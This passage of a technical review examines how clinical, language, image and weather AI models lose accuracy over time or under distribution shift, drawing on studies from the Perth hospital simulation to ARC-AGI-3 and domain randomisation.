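Bed error does not rise steadily with the interval. Retraining every three months gave a worse mean than every six, and retraining every year gave a worse mean than every two years. A few very bad weeks seem to explain the three-month result, since its median is slightly better than the six-month median. Over five years, the two-year copy is retrained only twice and the three-year copy once, so their results depend heavily on the dates. If the schedule started in July 2019, the two-year copy was retrained in July 2021, about half a year before COVID-19 cases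 in Western Australia peaked, and the three-year copy in July 2022, a few months after the peak. Data from one hospital over one period cannot separate the effect of the interval from the effect of the retraining dates. The gap between monthly and yearly retraining is large enough to take seriously, but the order of neighbouring rows is not reliable.

### What the pandemic did to the retrained copy

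COVID-19 affected the hospital in at least two ways. Daily visits dropped from 169 in the first quarter of 2020 to 128 in the second, when the weekly copy's bed error was 2.03, slightly lower than before the drop. Case numbers were highest in early 2022, and from that January the records began to look very different from those of the first year. The frozen copy's predictions got worse from then on, while the weekly copy's bed error fell from 3.08 in the last quarter of 2021 to 2.15 in the first quarter of 2022.

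The weekly copy's worst quarter was July to September 2021, with an error of 5.01, when the number of daily visits also fluctuated most. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the weekly copy's error and the variability of patient numbers. The 20 quarterly values they publish give the same figure, but the correlation drops to about 0.52 without that quarter. The link is probably real, but much of its strength comes from that one period. Frequent retraining worked better for a lasting change in the patients than for fluctuating visit numbers.

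The improvement in error from 2.47 to 1.78 compares different seasons, July to December 2019 (winter and spring in Perth) and January to June 2024 (summer and autumn). Over full years from July to June, the average error was 2.32, 2.86, 3.27, 2.47 and 1.95 from 2019–20 to 2023–24. It rose for two years and then fell, ending 16% below where it began. Daily visits also became less variable, with their standard deviation averaging 25.8 in the quarters of 2021–22 and 20.7 in those of 2023–24, so part of the improvement may be due to calmer conditions rather than the model.

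The exposure test would require a second copy, retrained weekly in the same way but on data from quiet years. The study compares the retrained copy only with a frozen one. This comparison shows that updates helped a great deal, but not whether the retrained copy learned anything from the pandemic that it would not have learned from ordinary records. The retrained system, meaning the model and its automatic updates, improved over the five years, but volatile periods made it worse while they lasted, and nothing in the results suggests that it gained from them later.

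### Four clinical systems that nobody updated

No doctor or manager acted on the forecasts in the Perth simulation. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) instead studied four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. The study covered 18 to 24 months in which nobody changed the systems' parameters, inputs or alert thresholds. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within a day, B predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D estimates 30-day risk from scans.

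The table also reports a second measure of calibration, the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks have the right spread, while a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
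| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Along with its later slope of 0.71, System A had a calibration intercept of −0.36, which means its predicted risks were also too high overall. If both numbers come from the same regression, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%. The Perth model underestimated risk, so a hospital cannot assume that an old model will err in a particular direction.

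In A and B, the predicted probabilities became inaccurate within months, while the ranking stayed accurate for longer. D was an exception, because its ranking declined as much as any system's even though its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. A hospital therefore has to monitor both the probabilities and the ranking.

Some of the loss may not be due to ageing. Models often score better in validation than in their first months of use, before the world has had much time to change. The drop from the first six months to the later period is a fairer estimate of ageing, at 1 to 4 points of AUROC and 0.06 to 0.17 of slope. Successful treatment could explain some of that drop too. Systems A and B prompt staff to act, and when a high score leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A and B do show the largest overestimates. Kopanitsa acknowledges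 that the model can influence outcomes, but the study cannot measure by how much.

Kopanitsa also looked for indicators that accompanied the loss of calibration. In system A, the standardised association with calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results that had not arrived yet, and unfinished forms. If they caused the loss of calibration, engineers could restore some accuracy by repairing the data feed, without retraining the model. The evidence that they did is thin, because each system has at most 24 monthly observations for five or six indicators, and any two quantities that trend over two years will be correlated. Missing inputs may still be useful as a warning even if they are not the cause, because they are visible at once, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C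 took two to eight weeks.

The study has one author and covers one organisation. The systems are anonymous and the data are restricted, so outsiders cannot check the results or find out whether the same products do better at other organisations. The study also excluded systems that had been retrained or adjusted, and those that remained may not be typical.

Older work shows a similar pattern. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes seven models of acute kidney injury that kept ranking patients about equally well over nine years while their calibration drifted. It also describes models of hospital mortality, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, that remained useful for more than a year before gradually declining.

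### The Epic sepsis model

Some models perform badly even before conditions change. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUROC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list possible reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so from the first day the model was partly detecting their suspicion.

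Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that each site can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its scores still weren't comparable across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

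The gain cannot be attributed entirely to fresher data, because Epic changed the algorithm at the same time. The evaluation also began immediately after local tuning, so it does not show how well the second version will perform over time. Continued use of the first version may matter more for reliability, since an update helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, about three years after the replacement came out, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

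*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other tools also scored lower in real use than the company had reported, and that their scores varied widely between hospitals.

### How much depends on the task and the model

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, proposed the term "AI aging" for the loss of quality as time passes after training. They combined four standard types of model with 32 data sets. For each of the 128 combinations, they repeatedly trained the model on a year of data ending at a random date and tested it after a random delay of d days. Their measure was

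E(d) = squared error after d days ÷ squared error at the time of training,

so that a value of 2 means the average squared error has doubled. They chose data with no abrupt changes and models that fitted well at first, and they observed degradation in 91% of the combinations.

It is easy to read too much into that percentage, because Vela and colleagues do not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation, and 26 of the 32 data sets concern flight delays or share prices. Some of the failures on share prices were probably inevitable. Models made of decision trees cannot predict prices far above the range in their training data, so they will eventually fail on any share that keeps rising.

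The individual curves show two patterns that an average loss per year would hide. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed badly. In other cases, the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad results widened.

A frozen model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, even if the change isn't visible on a plot. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, which therefore can't be literally true of a frozen model. Their results do support the narrower claim that the size of the visible change in the data is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, because some models are far more sensitive to change than others.

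The task makes at least as much difference. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tested GPT-2, an early language model, on eight tasks with training and test texts from different years. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. Over five years, the score fell by about 1 point when the model guessed a restaurant review's star rating, and by as much as 40 points when it guessed an American politician's party from a tweet. People praise a meal in much the same words every year. In the political data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Further training on recent text without labels recovered little of the loss. Training on recent examples with correct answers helped much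 more, but somebody has to supply the answers.

### Can developers project a model forward in time?

If a model's best weights move steadily from year to year, developers might be able to calculate next year's weights in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested this idea in *Temporal Generalization*, using news articles, headlines, titles of academic papers, satellite images and American school yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013. They first confirmed that a model performs worse over time without updates. On later months, a news model from January 2012 was about 30% worse than a copy updated monthly, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly.

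Their extrapolation method takes the latest change in the weights and continues it:

future weights ≈ current weights + α × (current weights − previous weights).

The number α sets how far to go. The researchers had to choose it using only past data, as a developer would. They compared the result with an average of past versions, several established training methods, and continued use of the newest version.

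Extrapolation was less accurate on later years than the newest version. It scored 66% against 71% for headline topics, 82% against 93% for predicting gender from yearbook photographs, and 13% against 32% on satellite images. Averaging past versions was also worse than the newest version on all of these tasks. A few of the other methods were slightly better on one task but worse on another. Shrinking all the newest version's weights by about 4% helped a little on news text and made no real difference elsewhere.

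The researchers then chose α with hindsight for the news summaries. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so the weights should have moved back towards their earlier values. One reason is that many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same outputs, so the weights can change without affecting the model's behaviour. Extrapolation worked well in an artificial example with a linear model, where only one setting fits and the true values follow a smooth curve.

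Madaan and colleagues conclude that any such forecast needs an explicit assumption about how the world will change. A hospital that plans to open a ward for the elderly in March can assume its patients will be older and adjust its risk score in February, but it has no similar assumption to work from before an unknown virus arrives. The language models in these experiments were small, with at most 770 million parameters. Larger models might behave differently, but the forecast would still require an assumption about what will change.

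### What a language model knows

A frozen language model's knowledge goes out of date unevenly, because most facts stay true and a few change every week. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models predicted text that appeared after their release. The models' performance was stable on new Wikipedia articles and gradually worsened on BBC news. In a sample of the texts, GPT-4o classed 98% of the Wikipedia articles as historical and 92% of the BBC articles as recent. An old model could already have learned most of what a new article on the history of India contains.

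Zhu and colleagues also found that larger and newer models tended to decline faster. A strong model can lose more than a weak one and still be ahead, so faster decline alone is no reason to prefer the weak one. Academic papers suddenly became easier to predict around March 2024, and the researchers suggest that academics had begun to write more like chatbots. If so, this is a rare case in which a change in the world made prediction easier for an unchanged model. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates of decline may not apply to current ones.

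Users of an online service can also mistake a change in the model for a change in the world. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Changes in the world cannot explain the difference, because the questions were identical. The developer may have changed the model, or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next.

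### Models that kept their accuracy

*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) tests more than 20 models that mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. All of them were trained on the same collection of Reuters articles from 1996 and 1997. Liu and Ritter labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 and compared each model's results on the old and new text.

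One older design lost 20% of its F1 score, while the largest versions of RoBERTa and T5, two language models from 2019, gained a little under 1%. To check whether the older designs had become too closely fitted to a test set that the field had used for two decades, the researchers reshuffled the 1990s articles into new training and test sets. The older designs did not get worse on these, which suggests that the passage of time caused the losses.

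Part of the explanation is that the task barely changed. The names in use change, but what counts as a person's name is the same as it was in 1996. Tasks involving star ratings and historical articles are similarly stable, and a model of such a task can work for years without being updated. The model's design also mattered, and within most model families the larger versions lost less performance.

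The successful taggers had also learned from more recent text than their 1990s labels suggest. Developers first trained them on huge collections of general text, some of it from as late as 2019, and then used the labels to teach them the task. Although the labels were 24 years older than the new test articles, much of the language and background knowledge the taggers had learned was only a year or two older. The general text did not include the test articles, but it probably mentioned many of the same people and organisations. Liu and Ritter attribute most of the decline in the other models to the age of their general text.

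## Does broader training remove the problem?

The long-lived name taggers were trained on general text that was both broad and recent, so their success cannot show how much breadth contributed. To test breadth fairly, researchers need to know something about how the training data relate to the test conditions. They have made the most progress on this in image recognition and weather forecasting, where they can remove one kind of example from the data and retrain the model.

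### Effective robustness

A model that scores well under a distribution shift may just be better in general. If one model recognises 80% of ordinary photographs and another 90%, the second will probably also do better on unusual photographs, even if it has no special ability to cope with them. Effective robustness is a measure that is meant to correct for this advantage.

Researchers take many models, plot each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, and fit a line. For any level of ordinary accuracy, the line gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a typical model. Then

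effective robustness = actual accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts.

If the line predicts 60% under shift and a model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points.

The line is usually straight only on a special scale. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, researchers fit it to the logit of each accuracy,

logit(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that, along the fitted line, the shift multiplies those odds by 0.375. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 3.375 to 1, or about 77%.

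A model that scores 80% and then 68% therefore has 8 points of effective robustness, while one that scores 90% and then 77% has none. A hospital should still prefer the second model, because it is more accurate in both conditions. Effective robustness is useful more narrowly, for finding out whether a change in training did more than improve the model overall.

### Image models and the web

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set, although the researchers had not tried to make the new photographs harder to classify.

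*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared many models on ImageNetV2 and several other natural shifts. Most models' accuracy on the shifted data was close to what their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. Among the more accurate models, those that did better than predicted were mainly ones trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set.

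In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted two CLIP models on seven shifts, including sketches and video frames, and both were clearly above the line on every one. Part of this advantage may come from how it is measured. The line describes models trained on ImageNet, and the ordinary test uses the same kind of images they trained on. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so even the ordinary test is somewhat unfamiliar to it. This already lowers its ordinary score, which is about 60%, and leaves a smaller drop between that score and its score on the shifted images.

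CLIP may also have done well on sketches because the web has many sketches. Fang and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models on different data and concluded that the diversity of the training images explained most of the gain, while learning from captions contributed little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested whether CLIP relied on close matches to the test images. They removed images from a web collection until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are, then trained CLIP on what remained. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall.

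In a later experiment, the same group removed whole styles from the training data instead of close matches. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that web-scale training had created an illusion of generalisation. The two results are compatible because CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but not a close match for each test sketch.

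*LAION-C* (2025) tested models on six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. The distortions were difficult for leading models, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Broad training therefore seems to give models some ability to handle unfamiliar distortions too. The test may become less informative over time because developers can train later models on the published images.

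### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

AI weather models learn from records of past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. An AI model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, then uses that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. Conventional models calculate these changes from the equations of physics. In principle, those equations also apply to a storm stronger than any on record, whereas an AI model can forecast such a storm only if something it learned from weaker ones carries over.

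Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether broader training removes the problem. They trained FourCastNet, an AI model, on data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and a quarter of the training samples in total. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

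The control version and the version with complete data both forecast the strengthening of these cyclones fairly well, but underestimated their full strength. In forecasts from the version without strong storms, central pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while a Category 5 storm in these data is below 970. When a cyclone was already stronger at the start of the forecast than any in that version's tropical data, that version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, as a moderate Category 3 storm. The usual test scores would not have revealed the defect, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and weaker cyclones.

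The reduced data still contained many storms with pressure below 988 hectopascals, but these did not help because they were outside the tropics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as vapour condenses in rising moist air, while storms further from the equator draw on temperature contrasts, so the same low pressure occurs with different winds.

Forecasts were much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean. A model trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the model trained on complete data. As with CLIP and sketches, the model could apply what it had learned to new examples of a familiar kind, even in a different place.

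The comparison with the control comes close to the exposure test, with training as the period of exposure. Both versions were trained on the same amount of data, but only one version's data included strong cyclones. Including them improved performance on later strong cyclones but brought no visible gain on other weather.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share this limit, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is relatively old and needs relatively little computing power to train. They also found that even the version trained on complete data did not reproduce the normal balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre. That version could forecast very strong storms without having learned one of the main physical relations that govern them, so adding that relation to the model might not make up for missing examples.

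One recent experiment had a more hopeful result. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates the rainfall of a whole storm from its first six hours. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced storms more extreme than any it was trained on. However, they had instructed it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one from the weather.

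An event that is unprecedented in one region may still resemble events from other regions in a model's global training data. In 2024 Dubai had rainfall roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because they had learned from similar events elsewhere.

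### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Removing data takes a lot of computation because each version must be trained from scratch. Researchers can instead test existing models on days when the weather broke records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physical model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each calendar month in every land grid cell outside the Antarctic, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017. Weather in 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

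The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES was better on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast length, with its largest lead in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and tended to make them too mild. Their shortfall grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature went past the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

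Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Developers trained the AI models in that comparison to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. The forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extreme ones. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather without this averaging.

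A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose temperatures vary around normal in a bell curve, and a physical forecast varies by the same amount, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. Moving every physical forecast 10% closer to normal minimises the average squared error, reducing it from 0.20 to 0.19 times the variance of temperature. But on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal, the physical forecast averages 9 degrees above normal and the adjusted one only 8.1. On days that turn out 15 degrees above normal, they average 13.5 and 12.15.

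The adjusted forecast is better overall but worse on extreme days, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, from 1.9 degrees to 2.85. Zhang and colleagues observed a very similar pattern. Because the example produces this pattern with no limit on what the model can predict and no weather outside its training data, a growing shortfall is weak evidence of such a limit.

Choosing days by their outcome can favour models that predict extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate. In the simplified example, the adjusted forecast would have been more accurate in that comparison, so averaging probably explains only part of the AI models' deficit.

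### Forecasts that give probabilities

As a remedy, Wessel and colleagues propose comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physical ensemble, IFS, on heat over land in 2022. They tested IFS both in its original form and after a standard statistical correction based on past errors. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

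The table below shows the results for records. The middle column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the other two cover forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over IFS | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records ÷ forecast records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | none | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
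| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Records were 48% more common than IFS predicted, while the AI ensembles predicted close to the right number. After the statistical correction, IFS missed about as few records as the AI models did, so much of its disadvantage seems to come from errors that can be found in past data. But the correction also made IFS overestimate how likely records were.

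The ranking depends partly on which dataset is used as the true weather. ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022, and the European Centre's newer high-resolution analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed IFS on the newer analysis, which developers had used to fine-tune them. Results on ERA5 were mixed, and IFS sometimes forecast records better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly. WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of IFS by 10% for records three days ahead and by 19% for records three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16% at the same lead times.

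At those stations, between 50% and 52% of records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS. Some of these misses probably occurred because each forecast covers a grid cell rather than a single thermometer. An emergency planner would still be wrong to treat the hottest forecast in an ensemble as the worst case.

Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may have trouble beyond their training data, but find that they still forecast record heat no worse than the physical ensemble. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise disputes the claim that AI forecasts generally fail past historical extremes. Neither conclusion contradicts the FourCastNet experiment, in which Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data. That is a much harder test of whether a model can forecast something new. A record temperature for one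 place in one month can be normal there in July or in a town further south, so a model may have seen similar temperatures in training.

Heat is also one of the easier extremes to study because temperature varies smoothly and there are many cases. Cyclones are harder. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physical ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for scoring. But it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%.

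The weak winds may have little to do with novelty. FGN's predicted storms had about the same range of strengths as those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not establish the cause. If the training data are responsible, training on more of the same data would reproduce the error. Hospital records have similar gaps. If staff at every hospital are too busy to enter the sickest patients' pulse, it will be missing even from the combined records of a thousand hospitals.

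An event can be rare because of its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but worse for the few cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Average track error alone would not have shown this weakness.

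Forecasters can combine the two approaches. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes an experiment on the North China floods of July 2023, in which researchers supplied a regional physical model with large-scale conditions from Pangu-Weather instead of from another physical model. This extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that weather services keep running physical models alongside AI. Most other uses of machine learning, including the hospital's risk score, have no set of equations that could provide an independent check.

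### Changing the question for a language model

Most researchers cannot afford to retrain a leading language model without one kind of text, and outsiders seldom know what its training data contained, so researchers usually change the test instead. They may alter the names or numbers in a problem, reword it, or add irrelevant information. These changes should lower a model's accuracy only if it depends on familiar wording and has not learned the method.

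*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tested language models on altered school mathematics problems. Changing only the numbers lowered most models' scores. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer lowered them much more, by up to 65 points for a small model. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model and one of the newest in the test, still lost between 17 and 18 points. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

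### New games for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 tests novelty more directly. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, measured how many actions people needed by testing about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

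ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

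| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It seems to have understood most of the games with both setups, but with the standard harness it often lost track of what it had worked out. OpenAI had found a similar effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol when it enabled retained reasoning and the compression of long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

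Generations of models have to be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Astra also learned the games quickly. At maximum effort with OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This qualifies the claim by Dupoux and colleagues that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. Astra's weights did not change while it played, but the model, with its notes and stored reasoning, learned the rules of each new game. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar games OpenAI had used in training, so the games may have been less novel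 to Astra than to the human players.

A distribution shift in a hospital is harder to handle than a new game. A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows that the rules are unknown and looks for them, whereas a risk score gets no signal that doctors have begun to treat high lactate earlier. Each action in a game has an immediate, deterministic result, so a mistaken idea about the rules soon leads to a wrong prediction. On a ward, the outcome arrives a day later, varies by chance and depends on what the nurses did after they saw the score. A player can also press the wrong button to find out what it does, but a hospital cannot deliberately give a patient the wrong treatment to see what happens. ARC Prize warns that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

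The same model's score at maximum effort varied by 36 points depending on how the harness, the software around the model, stored earlier work. A routine update to that software could therefore make the model much less reliable in a hospital, even if the patients and treatments stayed the same. The hospital would have to test the model and the harness together, and repeat the tests whenever either changed.

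## Does training on disorder make a model stronger?

Developers can broaden a model's training by collecting more data or by deliberately adding disorder. They blur photographs, corrupt sensor readings, vary the physics of a simulator, or run a program that searches for inputs the model gets wrong. Jin compares volatility to a vaccine and hopes that exposure to many small, recoverable disturbances will prepare a system for large, unforeseen ones.

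For disorder of this kind, the exposure test compares a model trained with it and one trained without it.

### How noise changes what a model learns

In the simplest method, developers add random errors to the training inputs and leave the correct answers alone. Take a model that estimates risk by multiplying each input x by a weight w and adding up the results, and suppose training minimises the squared error. With independent noise of variance σ² on every input, the average squared error for a patient with correct answer y becomes

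(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − …)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …).

The second term penalises large weights, so training spreads weight across inputs that carry the same information. Suppose two sensors measure each patient's pulse. Without noise, a model that puts a weight of 1 on one sensor does as well as a model that puts 0.5 on each. With noise, the penalty is σ² for the one-sensor model and only σ²/2 for the two-sensor model, so training favours using both. If one sensor later comes loose, the error in the score is half what it would be if the model relied on that sensor alone.

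This protection works only against independent errors. If the hospital replaces both sensors with a brand that reads ten beats too high, both models will be wrong by the same amount.

Data augmentation extends the idea to any alteration that should not change the correct answer. A mirrored or darkened photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so developers add altered copies to teach the model to ignore brightness and which way the dog faces. They have to know which differences the model can safely ignore. A hospital could blank out random laboratory values in the training data to prepare its risk score for late results. But if it doubled lactate readings at random and kept the recorded outcomes, the model would learn to disregard a real sign of danger.

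In robotics, developers often vary the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. Before each practice run, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight and lighting. A movement that works at only one level of friction fails in most runs. Training therefore favours movements that work across the whole range or, if the controller has a memory, movements that adjust to the conditions it detected in the last few moments.

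### A robot hand trained in simulation

OpenAI tested domain randomisation on a five-fingered robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another, and it trained only in simulation. The researchers counted how many positions the real hand reached in a row before it dropped the block, got stuck or completed 50. They also trained versions with one kind of disorder left out.

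| Disorder in the simulator | Median successes in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All kinds | 13 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| All except varied physics | 2 |
| All except hardware imperfections, such as play in the motors | 2 |
| None | 0 |

This is close to an exposure test, because none of the versions had controlled the real hand before, and a controller was usable only if it had trained with disorder. But training with all the disorder took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without any. Results also varied widely between trials, so the gap between 13 and 8.5 may not mean much.

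The middle rows suggest that the gain was specific to the kind of disorder used in training. The version without varied physics still trained with noisy sensors and imperfect motors, but these did not make up for the missing variation. The engineers also knew roughly what the controller would face, because they had set the ranges of variation around their measurements of the real hand. That knowledge helped greatly, and they would not have it for Jin's unforeseen events.

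### Does the gain extend to other kinds of disturbance?

Image recognition offers better evidence because researchers can apply many kinds of damage to the same photographs. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on distorted images. The networks surpassed people on the exact distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not protect a network against uniform random noise, although the two look much alike to a person.

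ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, made such comparisons routine. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Rusak, Schott and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (2020). They found that training with well-chosen random noise improved accuracy on many ImageNet-C corruptions that were absent from training, and matched the best methods of the time. Transfer to new kinds of disturbance is therefore possible, but seems to depend on details such as the strength of the noise.

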